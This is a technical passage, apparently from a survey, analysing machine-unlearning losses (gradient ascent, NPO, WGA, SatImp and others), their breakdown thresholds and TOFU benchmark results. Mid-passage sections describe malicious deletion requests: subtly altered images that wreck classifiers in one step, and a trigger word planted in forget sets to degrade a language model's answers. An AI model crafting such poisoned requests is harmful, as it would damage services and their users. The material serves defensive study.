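Take a model with one parameter $\theta$ that gives the label 1 a probability of $1/(1+e^{-\theta x})$. The retain set has $n_r$ examples at $x = 1$, the forget set has $n_f$ examples at $x = c$ (a positive number), and all of them have the label 1. With summed losses and a weight of $\lambda$ on the forget loss, GA with a retain term minimises

$$L(\theta) = n_r \log(1+e^{-\theta}) - \lambda n_f \log(1+e^{-c\theta})$$

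When $\theta$ is far below zero, the first logarithm is close to $|\theta|$ and the second to $c|\theta|$, so

$$L(\theta) \approx (n_r - \lambda n_f c)\,|\theta|$$

The total loss is therefore bounded below only if $\lambda n_f c \le n_r$. Above that threshold, the optimiser can lower the total loss indefinitely by making $\theta$ more negative, and the retain loss grows without limit. With 100 retain examples and $\lambda = 1$, a single forget example with $c$ above 100 is enough to cause this.

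The number $c$ is the forget example's leverage. If the forget inputs are no larger than the retain inputs, so that $c = 1$, breakdown takes 101 forget examples, just over half the data. Huber's estimator likewise has a breakdown point of 1/2 for location but $1/n$ for a regression slope, where one extreme input can outweigh all the others.

The retain loss can rise well before the model breaks down. With $c = 0.5$, breakdown requires more than 200 forget examples. Ten forget examples leave the minimum at $\theta = 6.1$, where the model gives the retained label a probability of 99.8%, but 150 move the minimum to $\theta = 0.9$, where that probability is 71%.

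Real forget examples also have features of their own, such as an author's name. We can represent these with a second input that is zero for every retain example. GA could then forget by changing only the second parameter, which would harm nothing. But it pushes on both parameters, and it keeps pushing after the label has become improbable. The first parameter comes to rest only where the retain examples pull back equally hard:

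$$n_r(1-p_r) = \lambda n_f c$$

$p_r$ is the probability of the correct label on a retain example. With 100 retain examples, $\lambda = 1$ and one forget example, $p_r$ settles at 90% for $c = 10$ and at 50% for $c = 50$. Above $c = 100$, no balance is possible and the retain loss grows forever. This is the same threshold as before, even though the total loss now has no minimum for any $c$. With a redescending push, the right-hand side shrinks towards zero as the second parameter moves, so the retained predictions can recover.

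These thresholds describe where a run can end, but whether it gets there depends on where it starts. In the one-parameter model with $c = 150$, a trained model at $\theta = 4$ gives the forget label a probability of almost 1. GA's push is then almost zero, and the retain examples move $\theta$ further up. The run diverges only if it starts below about $\theta = 0.005$, where that probability is still well below 1. High leverage is therefore most dangerous in an example that the model does not already fit well. *Why Some Models Resist Unlearning* (2026) derives a related condition for when training escapes the original solution. The condition depends on the numbers of retain and forget examples, the batch size and how strongly the examples are coupled.

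Most unlearning programs average each loss over its own set instead of summing. The condition then becomes $\lambda \bar c \le 1$, where $\bar c$ is the mean of $c$ over the forget set, and neither $n_r$ nor $n_f$ appears in it. With $\lambda = 1$, a lone forget example has as much weight as the whole retain set, so an input with $c = 2$ breaks the model even if there are a million retain examples. Other forget examples can dilute a bad one, so small requests are the most dangerous. If $\lambda = 0.5$ and the rest of the forget set has $c = 1$, the bad example needs $c > n_f + 1$ to break the model, which is 2 when it is alone and 101 in a set of 100.

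*Ascent Fails to Forget* (2025) proves a related result for logistic regression with a ridge penalty, a quadratic penalty on the size of the weights. As the penalty shrinks to zero and the coefficient on the forget loss approaches the ratio of forget to retain examples, the unlearned model's distance from the retrained reference grows without bound. In the same limit, the original model's distance from the reference goes to zero, so doing nothing would be better than unlearning. Alternating between ascent on the forget set and descent on the retain set barely helps, because with small learning rates it is nearly identical to doing both at once.

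### Forget losses that cannot fall below zero

A forget loss with a lower limit rules out this kind of breakdown. Suppose that $L_f$ is never negative and that the total loss at the end of training, at $\theta_T$, is no higher than at the start, at $\theta_0$:

$$L_r(\theta_T) + \lambda L_f(\theta_T) \;\le\; L_r(\theta_0) + \lambda L_f(\theta_0)$$

Dropping the non-negative term $\lambda L_f(\theta_T)$ gives

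$$L_r(\theta_T) - L_r(\theta_0) \;\le\; \lambda L_f(\theta_0)$$

The retain loss can rise by at most $\lambda$ times the initial forget loss, because any larger rise would outweigh the gain from lowering the forget loss. GA has no such bound, since its forget loss can fall without limit. *Not All Tokens Are Meant to Be Forgotten* (2025) attributes NPO's stability to the lower bound on its loss, which exists for any finite $\beta$.

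Under NPO, every forget answer starts with its original probability, so its initial loss is $\frac{2}{\beta}\log 2$ regardless of the answer or how extreme its input is. The next table shows the resulting bound for $\lambda = 1$. The last column gives the corresponding factor, $2^{2/\beta}$, by which the typical (geometric mean) probability of a retained token falls.

| $\beta$ | Largest rise in retain loss | Largest fall in typical probability |
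|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 13.9 | about a million-fold |
| 0.5 | 2.8 | 16-fold |
| 1 | 1.4 | 4-fold |
| 2 | 0.7 | 2-fold |

A model that spread its probability evenly over Llama-2's vocabulary of 32,000 tokens would have a loss of 10.4, so at $\beta = 0.1$ the bound allows a model that does worse than random guessing. This value of $\beta$ is common. *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (2026), for example, adopts it from earlier work. The bound goes to infinity as $\beta$ goes to zero, where NPO becomes GA. Wang and colleagues likewise found that NPO limits the damage less when $\beta$ is small.

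How serious a rise of 13.9 is depends on whether the retain loss is averaged or summed. The table assumes an average over tokens. If the loss is instead summed over each answer's tokens, the loss on a 40-token answer can rise by at most 13.9 in total, or 0.35 per token, which lowers the typical token's probability by at most 29%. Summing over examples also tightens the bound, since one forget example among 100 retain examples can then raise the retain loss by at most 13.9 in total, or 0.14 per example. The bound also depends on the choice of forget loss. The loss $p$, whose push has weight $p$, starts no higher than 1, so with $\lambda = 1$ and averaged losses it can raise the retain loss by at most 1.

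The bound covers only the data in the retain term. Dolgova and Stich (2026), in *Forgetting Has Neighbors*, prove that predictions on other inputs can still be wrong after random-label unlearning, which trains the model to give random labels to the forget examples. They study logistic regression with more parameters than examples and include the whole retain set in the loss. In the limit of long training and vanishing weight decay, the unlearned model agrees with the retrained reference on every retain example but can disagree on new inputs that resemble the forget examples. If a new input is the sum of a combination of retain inputs and a combination of forget inputs, the unlearned model keeps the part of the reference's log-odds that comes from the retain inputs and loses the rest.

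The other assumption, that the total loss never rises, fails when a step is too long. A learning rate that suits ordinary examples may be far too large for one with a steep gradient, and the next experiment relied on this.

### Ten altered images

In *Unlearn and Burn*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024) looked for the most harmful forget sets they could build. They imagined a service that accepts deletion requests from the people who supplied its training data but does not check that the submitted images are the ones it trained on. The attacker slightly changes the pixels of a few training images and asks the service to forget the altered images, which look much like the originals.

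The targets were two image classifiers, a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, and a ResNeXt-50 trained on ImageNet, which has a thousand. The forget sets contained 10, 20, 50 or 100 images. Huang and colleagues tuned GA to work well on honest requests, which ask the model to forget unaltered images. After such requests, the CIFAR-10 model still classified about 98 to 99% of the retained images and 87 to 88% of the test images correctly.

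With altered images, test accuracy fell to as little as 3.6% on CIFAR-10 and 0.4% on ImageNet. The CIFAR-10 figure is well below the 10% expected from random guessing, so the model had become systematically wrong. Ten images lowered accuracy on the retained CIFAR-10 data by 91 percentage points on average. On ImageNet, ten images lowered accuracy by 32 points on average, with large differences between forget sets, and a hundred lowered it by 97. Huang and colleagues also targeted single CIFAR-10 classes, and accuracy on those classes fell sharply while the other classes lost less than 10 points.

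Every forget set fit into one batch of 128, and the program made one pass over it, so a single gradient step caused all of this damage. That rules out the gradual divergence that Zhang and colleagues use to explain the usual collapse. A persistent push can't matter in a single step either, because training has not yet made the images improbable.

The more likely cause is leverage, meaning large derivatives of the logits with respect to the parameters. Softmax limits the length of the gradient on the logits to $\sqrt2$ for any image. Altering an image that the model has learned well can raise this gradient from almost zero up to the limit. Any further increase in the parameter gradient must come from the derivatives of the logits, which have no such limit. Huang and colleagues suspect that small changes in the pixels cause much larger changes in the gradients. The direction of the step matters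 as well as its length, since the attacker chooses all the images and can make their gradients point the same harmful way.

Adding a retain term to GA made almost no difference. With either an ordinary retain loss or a penalty on the KL divergence from the original model's predictions, GA still lost between 89 and 97 points of retained accuracy in the worst cases. We should expect this because GA took only one step. The KL penalty is at its minimum before the model changes, so its gradient is exactly zero. The ordinary retain loss has a small gradient because the model already fits the retained images. Either term could have pulled the model back on a second step.

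Unaltered images can also damage the model. Huang and colleagues considered a service that keeps altered images out by replacing each submitted image with the closest match in its stored training data. They drew 3,000 random forget sets of ten genuine images. A normal set gave an error rate of 3.8% on the retained data, and the worst set gave 30.9%. GA had this weakness only with small forget sets, as the averaged condition would suggest. When Huang and colleagues retrained the model from scratch instead, the choice of images mattered slightly more in large forget sets, because leaving out more data lets a bad selection do more harm.

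The effect of the altered images also depended partly on the model they were built for. Sets of ten that Huang and colleagues built for one CIFAR-10 classifier lowered a different classifier's accuracy by 48 points on average, while sets of a hundred lowered it by only 4. Knowing the exact loss mattered much less. Sets of 20 built for one of the three GA variants lowered accuracy by more than 90 points in the worst cases when used against the others.

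Huang and colleagues prove that a similar attack exists for a linear classifier whose weight vector is the sum of $y_i x_i$ over the training examples. A single ascent step of the right size subtracts an example's term, which removes the example perfectly. In the attack, each forgotten input is first moved a distance $\varepsilon$ along the weight vector, in the direction that agrees with its label. The inputs are nearly orthogonal and have length about 1, so the weight vector has length about $\sqrt n$, and each subtraction now also removes a fraction $\varepsilon/\sqrt n$ of the whole vector. After somewhat more than $\sqrt n/\varepsilon$ subtractions, the vector points backwards and the classifier gets every retained example wrong. With $\varepsilon = 0.5$, that takes about 20 examples out of 100, or 200 out of 10,000. For a fixed $\varepsilon$, the share of the data the attacker needs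 therefore shrinks towards zero as the data set grows.

This proof does not fully explain the experiments. The linear attack works by adding up many small contributions, but the image-classifier experiments averaged gradients, so a larger forget set did not automatically strengthen the attack. Huang and colleagues acknowledge this difference.

### Weights and the first step

NPO's weight would not have helped, because these experiments took only one step, and NPO's first step is the same as GA's. The bound on NPO's retain loss does not protect the model either, because one long step can raise the total loss.

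A weight of $p$ would have helped somewhat. It limits the push to $p(1-p)$, which is at most 0.25 and is close to zero when the model assigns the image's label a very low probability, so an attacker who relied on such images would achieve little. But an attacker who knew about the weight could look for images with $p$ near 0.5 and high leverage, because the weight doesn't limit the derivatives of the logits.

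Clipping directly limits the length of the step. Under ordinary gradient descent, clipping each example's gradient to a length of $\tau$ keeps the averaged step within $\eta\tau$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. Clipping the batch average gives the same bound here. It usually has the weakness that one outlier can dominate the average over the benign examples, but this is irrelevant when the whole batch is malicious. A short step in a carefully chosen direction might still do harm, though much less than a long one.

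The choice of optimiser may matter as much as the weight. Huang and colleagues used stochastic gradient descent with momentum, whose first step is proportional to the gradient. Adam, the usual choice for language models, cancels the gradient's overall scale, so an attacker can control the direction of the first step but has little control over its length. The attack might therefore work less well under Adam. A service could also measure the retain loss after each step and undo any step that raises the total, which would restore the assumption behind the bound.

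All of this is reasoning from the formulas. Huang and colleagues tested only GA and its two variants with retain terms, and left other methods and language models to future work. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have tried the attack on NPO, a weight of $p$ or per-example clipping.

### The influence of ordinary examples

How much does one example contribute when nobody has tampered with it? For GA the answer requires retraining or an unreliable approximation, but a method without gradient steps allows an exact calculation. Batorski, Spurek and Swoboda (2026), in *GROM*, edit a weight matrix by adding the matrix $P$ that minimises

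$$\frac{w_r}{r}\|PX_r\|^2 + \frac{w_f}{s}\|PX_f - D\|^2 + \mu\|P\|^2$$

The columns of $X_r$ and $X_f$ are the layer's inputs at $r$ retain tokens and $s$ forget tokens, and $w_r$ and $w_f$ are weights. $D$ is the change in output that lowers the logits of the forgotten tokens. This is a ridge regression. Unlike GA's loss, its curvature is always positive, so it has a unique solution.

Batorski and colleagues measured an example's influence on TOFU by removing it, solving for the edit again, and dividing the size of the change by the size of the whole edit. The largest ratio was 0.173 with 40 forget examples, 0.079 with 120 and 0.042 with 400. If 400 examples made equal contributions at right angles to each other, each would have a ratio of $1/\sqrt{400} = 0.05$, so no single example dominated.

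Batorski and colleagues also derive an approximate upper limit on an example's influence:

$$\frac{w_f}{s\,\mu}\,\|D_i\|\,\|C_i\|$$

Here $C_i$ contains the example's inputs to the layer and $D_i$ is its part of $D$. The program sets $D_i$ in advance, so $D_i$ cannot grow during unlearning. $C_i$ is the example's leverage, which the method does not cap. The limit falls in proportion to $1/s$, and Batorski and colleagues take their measurements as confirmation, but the measured share fell only about fourfold when the number of examples rose tenfold. The limit applies to the absolute size of the contribution, while the measurements are relative to the whole edit, whose size can also change.

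Across the 400 examples, influence depended mostly on how many of an answer's words were distinctive of the forget set (rank correlation 0.85). The answer's length was a weaker predictor (0.52), and how well the model had memorised the answer hardly mattered (between -0.1 and 0.1). Length can matter more in other methods. *Simplicity Prevails* (2024) reports that NPO forgets long answers better than short ones, with a forget quality of 0.81 for the longer half of TOFU's 5% forget set and 0.58 for the shorter half. It attributes the difference to NPO's comparison with the original model.

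These results are reassuring about honest requests, but we can infer little about the worst example an attacker could build from the largest influence among 400 ordinary ones. The model also depended on the retain term. When Batorski and colleagues set that term's weight to zero, model utility fell to 0.000, even though the method takes no ascent steps and limits the size of the edit.

### Requests that language models never learned

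A forget set can harm a model even when nobody intends it to. People who ask a company to delete their personal details cannot see which details the model has memorised, so they may list facts that it never learned. Under gradient ascent, a well-memorised answer starts with a push close to zero, while the words of an unknown answer can have a push close to 1 from the first step.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Confess What You Know*, tested gradient ascent (GA) on TOFU with 20 invented authors. For each author, the forget set contained five facts that the model had learned. In a second version, they added five facts about the same author that the model had never seen. After 60 steps of GA, the probability of the right answers on the retain set had fallen from 0.995 to 0.658 in the first version and to 0.412 in the second. The unknown facts caused almost no extra forgetting, since the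 probability of the learned facts ended at 0.312 without them and 0.292 with them.

Kim and colleagues trace the damage to the direction of the gradients. To first order, a small ascent step on the forget set changes the retain loss by the learning rate times the inner product of the forget and retain gradients. This product was far larger for the unknown facts than for the learned ones throughout training. They explain that the gradient of an unknown fact has no specific memory to act on, so it overlaps broadly with everything else the model knows.

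A weight of $p$ would nearly remove the influence of an answer that the model already finds improbable. NPO's weight would not, because it begins at 1 for both known and unknown facts. Kim and colleagues' main experiments, on the 10% TOFU task with Llama-2-7B, give some evidence that NPO does not consistently protect retained answers when many facts in the forget set are unknown to the model. They compared ways of building a forget set without access to the original data. In one set, 91% of the facts were unknown, and the retained answers had a probability of 0.53 after GA and 0.45 after NPO, at a similar level of forgetting. In another set, 68% were unknown, and the probability was 0.37 after GA and 0.58 after NPO, but NPO also forgot much less.

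### Malicious requests to language models

*Keeping an Eye on LLM Unlearning* (Ren, Dai and colleagues, 2025) reports the closest test so far of whether NPO resists a malicious request. The attacker supplies the forget set but does not control the unlearning method. The attack adds a common polite word such as "please" to a third of the forget questions, so that the model learns to associate the word itself with not giving the correct answer. Ren and colleagues then asked the model other questions about retained authors, real authors and general facts, with and without the word. The scores, averaged over five random seeds, measure how much of the correct answer's wording the model reproduced.

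| Model and share forgotten | Method | Questions with the word: honest request | Questions with the word: malicious request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, 5% | Gradient difference | 0.66 | 0.24 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 5% | NPO | 0.74 | 0.55 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 10% | Gradient difference | 0.68 | 0.16 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 10% | NPO | 0.73 | 0.22 |
| Mistral-7B, 10% | Gradient difference | 0.41 | 0.06 |
| Mistral-7B, 10% | NPO | 0.56 | 0.01 |

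NPO did clearly better in only one of these settings, the 5% task on Llama. On Mistral, its score fell almost to zero. Ren and colleagues suspect that the larger task did more harm because it involved more training steps. Training the model to answer "I don't know" instead also damaged it. In the 10% task, the score fell from 0.50 to 0.16 on Llama and from 0.44 to 0.19 on Mistral.

On questions without the added word, the malicious request made little difference. NPO's score on Llama in the 10% task was 0.73 after an honest request and 0.77 after a malicious one. A company that checked the model only on ordinary questions would have missed the damage. The retain-loss bound doesn't rule out this damage, because the retain term kept the model stable on the kind of question it contained, and the damage appeared on other questions.

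As a remedy, Ren and colleagues extend the retain term by putting a forget question in front of a retain question and training the model to answer the retain question normally. This raised scores on questions with the word to 0.68 for gradient difference and 0.73 for NPO on Llama in the 10% task, about the same as after an honest request. On Mistral, scores reached only about 0.2. Removing the forget examples with the highest loss, which resembles trimming outliers in robust statistics, helped less on Llama. It raised the average over the three methods from 0.18 to 0.34, compared with 0.67 for the extra retain term. The altered questions are natural sentences with ordinary losses, so a filter based on loss tends to miss them.

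Unlike the one-step attack on image classifiers, this attack needs many steps and a large forget set, and it changes what the model associates with a word instead of producing an enormous gradient. It shows that NPO's weights do not make a language model safe from malicious requests, but it doesn't show whether ten carefully built examples could destroy one.

Accidental flaws in the forget set seem much less harmful than deliberate ones. *LLM Unlearning on Noisy Forget Sets* (Wang, Jia and colleagues, 2025) tested NPO and RMU on forget data that were incomplete, reworded or watermarked. RMU is a method that scrambles a model's internal representation of the forget text. Both methods still worked well as long as the data kept their main meaning. Random noise rarely points in the most harmful direction, which an attacker would search for.

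To keep attackers out, *From Anchors to Supervision* (2026) proposes letting users submit only a name, because crafted requests can plant hidden behaviour in a model and an audit of the submitted data may miss it. The company would then build the forget set itself. But a set built this way can contain many facts that the model never learned. When Kim and colleagues generated forget sets from the model's own output, unknown facts made up 91% of the set with simple prompting and 54% with their own method, which filters out answers that the model does not give consistently.

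Limiting the size of each request would not be enough either, because damage accumulates across requests. The survey *SoK* (2025) calculates that a 3% utility loss per request would compound to about 45% after 20 requests, and notes that the loss per request is often much larger. To stay below a breakdown threshold, a service would have to count every forget example it had ever accepted.

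## Weights that shrink as a token is forgotten

Gradient ascent (GA) pushes down a token's logit with a gradient of size $1-p$, which approaches 1 as the token's probability $p$ falls to zero. Several unlearning losses multiply this gradient by a weight that shrinks with $p$. On TOFU, models trained with such weights remember much more of the material they are meant to keep than models trained with plain GA. Nearly all of that evidence comes from runs with a retain term, and without one the model collapses under most of these weights.

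### Weighted gradient ascent

Wang and colleagues call their version *weighted gradient ascent* (WGA). It multiplies each token's term in the GA loss by a power of the token's probability:

$$L_{\mathrm{WGA}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{k} p_{ik}^{\alpha}\,\log p_{ik}$$

Here $p_{ik}$ is the probability of the $k$-th token in forget answer $i$. Setting $\alpha = 0$ gives GA. For $\alpha > 0$, the push is $p^\alpha(1-p)$, which peaks at $p = \alpha/(\alpha+1)$ and returns to zero as $p$ falls toward zero.

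The program has to recompute the weight at every step but treat it as a constant when it takes the gradient. Each token then contributes

$$p^\alpha\,\nabla\log p \;=\; p^{\alpha-1}\,\nabla p \;=\; \nabla\!\left(\frac{p^\alpha}{\alpha}\right)$$

So WGA takes the same steps as gradient descent on the loss $p^\alpha/\alpha$, which always lies between 0 and $1/\alpha$. With $\alpha = 5$, the value Wang and colleagues used for the smaller TOFU tasks, no token can have a loss above 0.2.

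WGA is gradient ascent on *generalised cross-entropy*, $(1-p^q)/q$, with $q = \alpha$. Researchers use this loss to train classifiers on partly mislabelled data. It becomes ordinary cross-entropy as $q$ goes to zero and $1-p$ at $q = 1$. In between, it reduces the influence of labels that the model finds very unlikely, since they are probably wrong. Classifier training normally keeps $q$ at or below 1. As a token's probability falls, WGA with $\alpha = 5$ therefore reduces its weight much earlier than those classifiers do for a suspicious label.

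If the program differentiated the weight as well, it would minimise $p^\alpha\log p$ itself. The derivative of that function is $p^{\alpha-1}(1+\alpha\log p)$, which is zero at

$$p = e^{-1/\alpha}$$

For $\alpha = 5$ this is about 0.82. Training would lower a memorised token's probability from 0.99 to 0.82 and stop there, and it would raise a token at 0.5 to 0.82. Wang and colleagues' formula does not specify whether the weight is held constant when taking the gradient, but their results leave little doubt that it was. In the 5% task, extraction strength on the forget set fell from 0.77 to 0.005, whereas a model that gave every answer token a probability of 0.82 would still reproduce the answers word for word.

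The bound of $1/\alpha$ also limits the damage to retained data, as long as training never raises the total loss. If both losses are averages over tokens and have equal weight, WGA with $\alpha = 5$ can raise the retain loss by at most 0.2, which lowers the typical retained token's probability by at most 18%.

### Six other losses

*Token-wise NPO*, also from Wang and colleagues, applies the weight from Negative Preference Optimization (NPO) to each token instead of the whole answer:

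$$w = \frac{2p^\beta}{p^\beta + p_{\mathrm{ref}}^\beta}$$

where $p_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the token's probability under the original model. The weight starts at 1 for every token, including tokens that the original model already found unlikely. Wang and colleagues used $\beta = 4$ or 5 here, compared with 0.5 for whole answers. They also tried multiplying this weight by $p^\alpha$, which makes it fade sooner.

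SimNPO, the method introduced in *Simplicity Prevails*, drops the comparison with the original model. It uses the geometric mean $\bar p$ of the probabilities of an answer's $T$ tokens and gives all of them the same weight:

$$w = \frac{1}{T}\cdot\frac{2\bar p^{\,\beta}}{1+\bar p^{\,\beta}}$$

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025) introduced *SatImp* in *Exploring Criteria of Loss Reweighting to Enhance LLM Unlearning*. It weights each token by $w = p^{\beta_1}(1-p)^{\beta_2}$. They first labelled by hand the TOFU tokens that carry each answer's meaning. Four people reviewed every example, and a label counted if at least half agreed. The important tokens tended to be less probable, so Yang and colleagues used $1-p$ as an automatic stand-in for importance. They set $\beta_1 = 5$ and $\beta_2 = 1$, which makes SatImp push hardest on tokens with a probability of about 0.71. Integrating its gradient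 gives a loss of at most 1/30.

*Unlikelihood*, a loss from research on text generation, is $-\log(1-p)$. Its push is $p$, so it acts most strongly on tokens the model is certain about, where GA's push of $1-p$ is weakest. Unlikelihood has a lower limit of zero but no upper limit. For a token with a probability of 0.99, the loss starts at 4.6, so its guarantee for retained data is much weaker than WGA's.

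The *inverted hinge loss*, from *Towards Robust and Parameter-Efficient Knowledge Unlearning for LLMs*, is

$$L = 1 + p - p'$$

where $p'$ is the probability of the most likely other token. It lies between 0 and 2, and its push on the forgotten token is $p(1-p+p')$, which fades with $p$. But the loss also raises the logit of the other token with a force of $p'(1-p'+p)$. When the original token has vanished and $p'$ is 0.5, that force is still 0.25. Training therefore continues to change the model until it is certain of the replacement.

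*BLADE* uses a clamped entropy loss, $\max(0,\,\tau\log V - H)$, where $H$ is the entropy of the model's prediction, $V$ is the vocabulary size and $\tau$ is a fraction between 0 and 1. When $H$ is below the threshold $\tau\log V$, the push on a token with probability $p$ is $p(\log p + H)$. The loss doesn't depend on which token is correct. It pushes down every token whose probability is above $e^{-H}$ and pushes up the rest. The push becomes zero once $H$ reaches the threshold, much like the rejection point of Tukey's biweight, whereas all the other losses here keep a small push at any probability above zero.

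The next table gives the push on one forgotten token under the following assumptions. For token-wise NPO, the token's probability started at 0.99. For SimNPO, all the tokens in the answer have the same probability, and the push is multiplied by the answer's length. For the inverted hinge loss, one other token has all the remaining probability. For the clamped entropy, the remaining probability is spread evenly over the other tokens in a 32,000-token vocabulary, and $\tau = 0.9$.

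| Loss | Range per token | $p=0.9$ | $p=0.5$ | $p=0.1$ | $p=0.001$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GA | no lower limit | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| WGA, $\alpha=1$ | 0 to 1 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.001 |
| WGA, $\alpha=5$ | 0 to 0.2 | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.00001 | $10^{-15}$ |
| Token-wise NPO, $\beta=4$ | starts at 0.35 | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.0002 | $2\times10^{-12}$ |
| SimNPO, $\beta=2.5$ | 0 to 0.55 | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.006 | $6\times10^{-8}$ |
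| SatImp, $\beta_1=5$, $\beta_2=1$ | 0 to 0.03 | 0.006 | 0.008 | 0.00001 | $10^{-15}$ |
| Unlikelihood | no upper limit | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.001 |
| Inverted hinge | 0 to 2 | 0.18 | 0.50 | 0.18 | 0.002 |
| Clamped entropy | 0 to 9.3 | 1.13 | 2.59 | 0 | 0 |

The losses differ in strength as well as shape. At $p = 0.9$, the gradient of unlikelihood is about 150 times as large as that of SatImp. If a retain term is added with a fixed weight, switching between these losses changes the balance between forgetting and retaining. When an experiment finds less damage under SatImp, the weaker forget loss may be as much the cause as its better shape.

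### Two comparisons on TOFU

Wang and colleagues compared their losses with older ones on Llama-2-7B and the smaller Phi-1.5. To choose settings, they blended each unlearned model's parameters with the original's until most of the general performance had returned, then measured how much knowledge of the forget set remained. Every method in their final comparison had a retain term based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Yang and colleagues ran a similar comparison with a cross-entropy retain term. The table shows both sets of results for the 5% task on Llama-2-7B. "Retained" and "forgotten" are the extraction strengths on the answers meant to be kept and the answers meant to be forgotten.

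| Method | Wang and colleagues: utility | Retained | Forgotten | Yang and colleagues: utility | Retained | Forgotten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.63 | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.63 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| GA | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.53 | 0.21 | 0.00 |
| NPO | 0.53 | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.11 |
| Token-wise NPO | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.02 | – | – | – |
| SimNPO | – | – | – | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.20 |
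| WGA | 0.64 | 0.47 | 0.01 | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.00 |
| SatImp | – | – | – | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.00 |

In Wang and colleagues' runs, WGA left the model's utility slightly above its original value, but extraction strength on retained answers fell from 0.83 to 0.47. That was still nearly three times the value for NPO, and WGA also forgot more. In the 10% task, where they raised $\alpha$ to 7, extraction strength on retained answers was 0.66 with WGA and 0.13 with NPO. Wang and colleagues explain WGA as a form of early stopping and recommend it as the default, partly because it has only one setting to tune.

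None of this brings the model close to the retrained reference. Forget quality in the 5% task was about $10^{-16}$ under WGA and $10^{-10}$ under NPO, both far below the pass mark of 0.05. Under token-wise NPO it was $10^{-32}$, the same as before unlearning. Yang and colleagues found the same ordering, with NPO just passing at 0.052 and WGA at about $10^{-7}$. Token weights push the probability of the answers below what a model that never saw them would assign, which helps erase content but makes the model a worse match for the reference.

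GA ended with a utility of 0.00 in one paper and 0.53 in the other, even though both groups used the same model, forget set, batch size, number of passes and peak learning rate. The retain term most likely explains the difference. When Yang and colleagues removed theirs, GA's utility in this task fell to 0.0006.

Wang and colleagues' KL term may simply lose its grip on a model that has started to collapse. They write it as the divergence of the current predictions $p$ from the original ones $q$, and its gradient on the logit of a token $v$ is

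$$p_v\left(\log\frac{p_v}{q_v} - \mathrm{KL}\right)$$

If the model puts nearly all its probability on one wrong token, this gradient fades for every token in the vocabulary, so the penalty is large but has little effect on the model. Cross-entropy still gives the right token a gradient of size close to 1. Wang and colleagues preferred the KL term after testing retain terms with NPO, which does not push the model into that state so quickly. Other differences could also have contributed, and neither group isolated the cause. Wang and colleagues capped the length of the gradient, and Yang and colleagues lowered the learning rate steadily after the first pass.

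Tuning also accounts for much of WGA's lead over NPO. Wang and colleagues ran NPO with $\beta = 0.5$ and a retain weight of 1. Yang and colleagues searched for the best $\beta$ between 0.05 and 0.2 and the best retain weight between 0.2 and 0.5. With that treatment, NPO's utility rose to within 0.003 of WGA's, and its retained extraction strength was 0.58 instead of 0.17. WGA still kept more and forgot more, but the gap was much smaller. (Yang and colleagues give $\alpha = 2$ as their setting for WGA, but its scores on Llama match the run with $\alpha = 1$ in their own sweep.)

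The two papers share two authors, so they are not independent. *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (2025) also states that WGA works better than NPO's weights on whole answers, but it cites Yang and colleagues for this claim, so it does not add a third result.

### The shape and the size of the weight

Yang and colleagues came close to testing the redescending push directly. They trained with the weight $p^\alpha$, which shrinks as the token is forgotten, and with $(1-p)^\alpha$, which grows. The growing weight gives a push of $(1-p)^{\alpha+1}$, which is weaker than GA's for a well-remembered token but still approaches 1 for a forgotten one. The next table shows the retained extraction strength for the 5% task on Llama-2-7B, with a retain term.

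| Power $\alpha$ | Shrinking weight $p^\alpha$ | Growing weight $(1-p)^\alpha$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.28 | 0.17 |
| 0.1 | 0.43 | 0.27 |
| 0.3 | 0.54 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 0.66 | 0.31 |
| 2 | 0.66 | 0.35 |
| 5 | 0.67 | 0.39 |

All of these runs forgot almost completely, with an extraction strength of at most 0.01 on the forget set. The shrinking weight kept far more of the retained answers than the growing one at every power from 0.1 upwards. The difference was even larger for Phi-1.5. At $\alpha = 1$, the retained score was 0.48 with the shrinking weight and 0.09 with the growing one.

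Both weights in the first row are almost exactly 1, so the two runs are nearly the same as plain GA. Plain GA scored 0.21 and the two runs scored 0.17 and 0.28, which gives a rough idea of the noise. Results probably vary more near collapse than in stable runs, but the difference of 0.02 between SatImp and WGA in the main comparison is too small to mean much.

A weaker forget loss explains part of the improvement. In a related experiment, Yang and colleagues gave every token a constant weight of 0.5, which halves GA's loss relative to the retain term without changing the loss's shape. The retained score rose from 0.21 to 0.36.

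The run with $\alpha = 0.1$ separates the two effects better. At $p = 0.5$, the weight is 0.93, so the push is nearly as strong as GA's while the model is still forgetting. The weight drops to 0.5 at $p = 0.001$ and to 0.1 at $p = 10^{-10}$. Reducing the push mainly on tokens that were already improbable was enough to raise the retained score to 0.43, about twice GA's. This is probably the best evidence that continuing to push on forgotten tokens causes damage.

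Most of the benefit was already present at $\alpha = 1$. Raising $\alpha$ further made forgetting less complete, most visibly in the 1% task, which has the fewest training steps. In that task, raising $\alpha$ from 1 to 5 increased the retained score from 0.76 to 0.82 but also increased the score on forgotten answers from 0.05 to 0.10.

### Weighting tokens or whole answers

NPO and SimNPO compute one weight for an entire answer, and that weight can be wrong for individual tokens. Suppose the model still gives 39 of an answer's 40 tokens a probability of 0.99, but training has reduced the probability of the other token from 0.99 to one in a million.

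| Method | Weight on the 39 remembered tokens | Push on each of them | Push on the forgotten token |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPO, $\beta=0.5$ | 0.002 | 0.00002 | 0.002 |
| SimNPO, $\beta=2.5$ | 0.58 | 0.006 | 0.58 |
| WGA, $\alpha=1$ | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.000001 |

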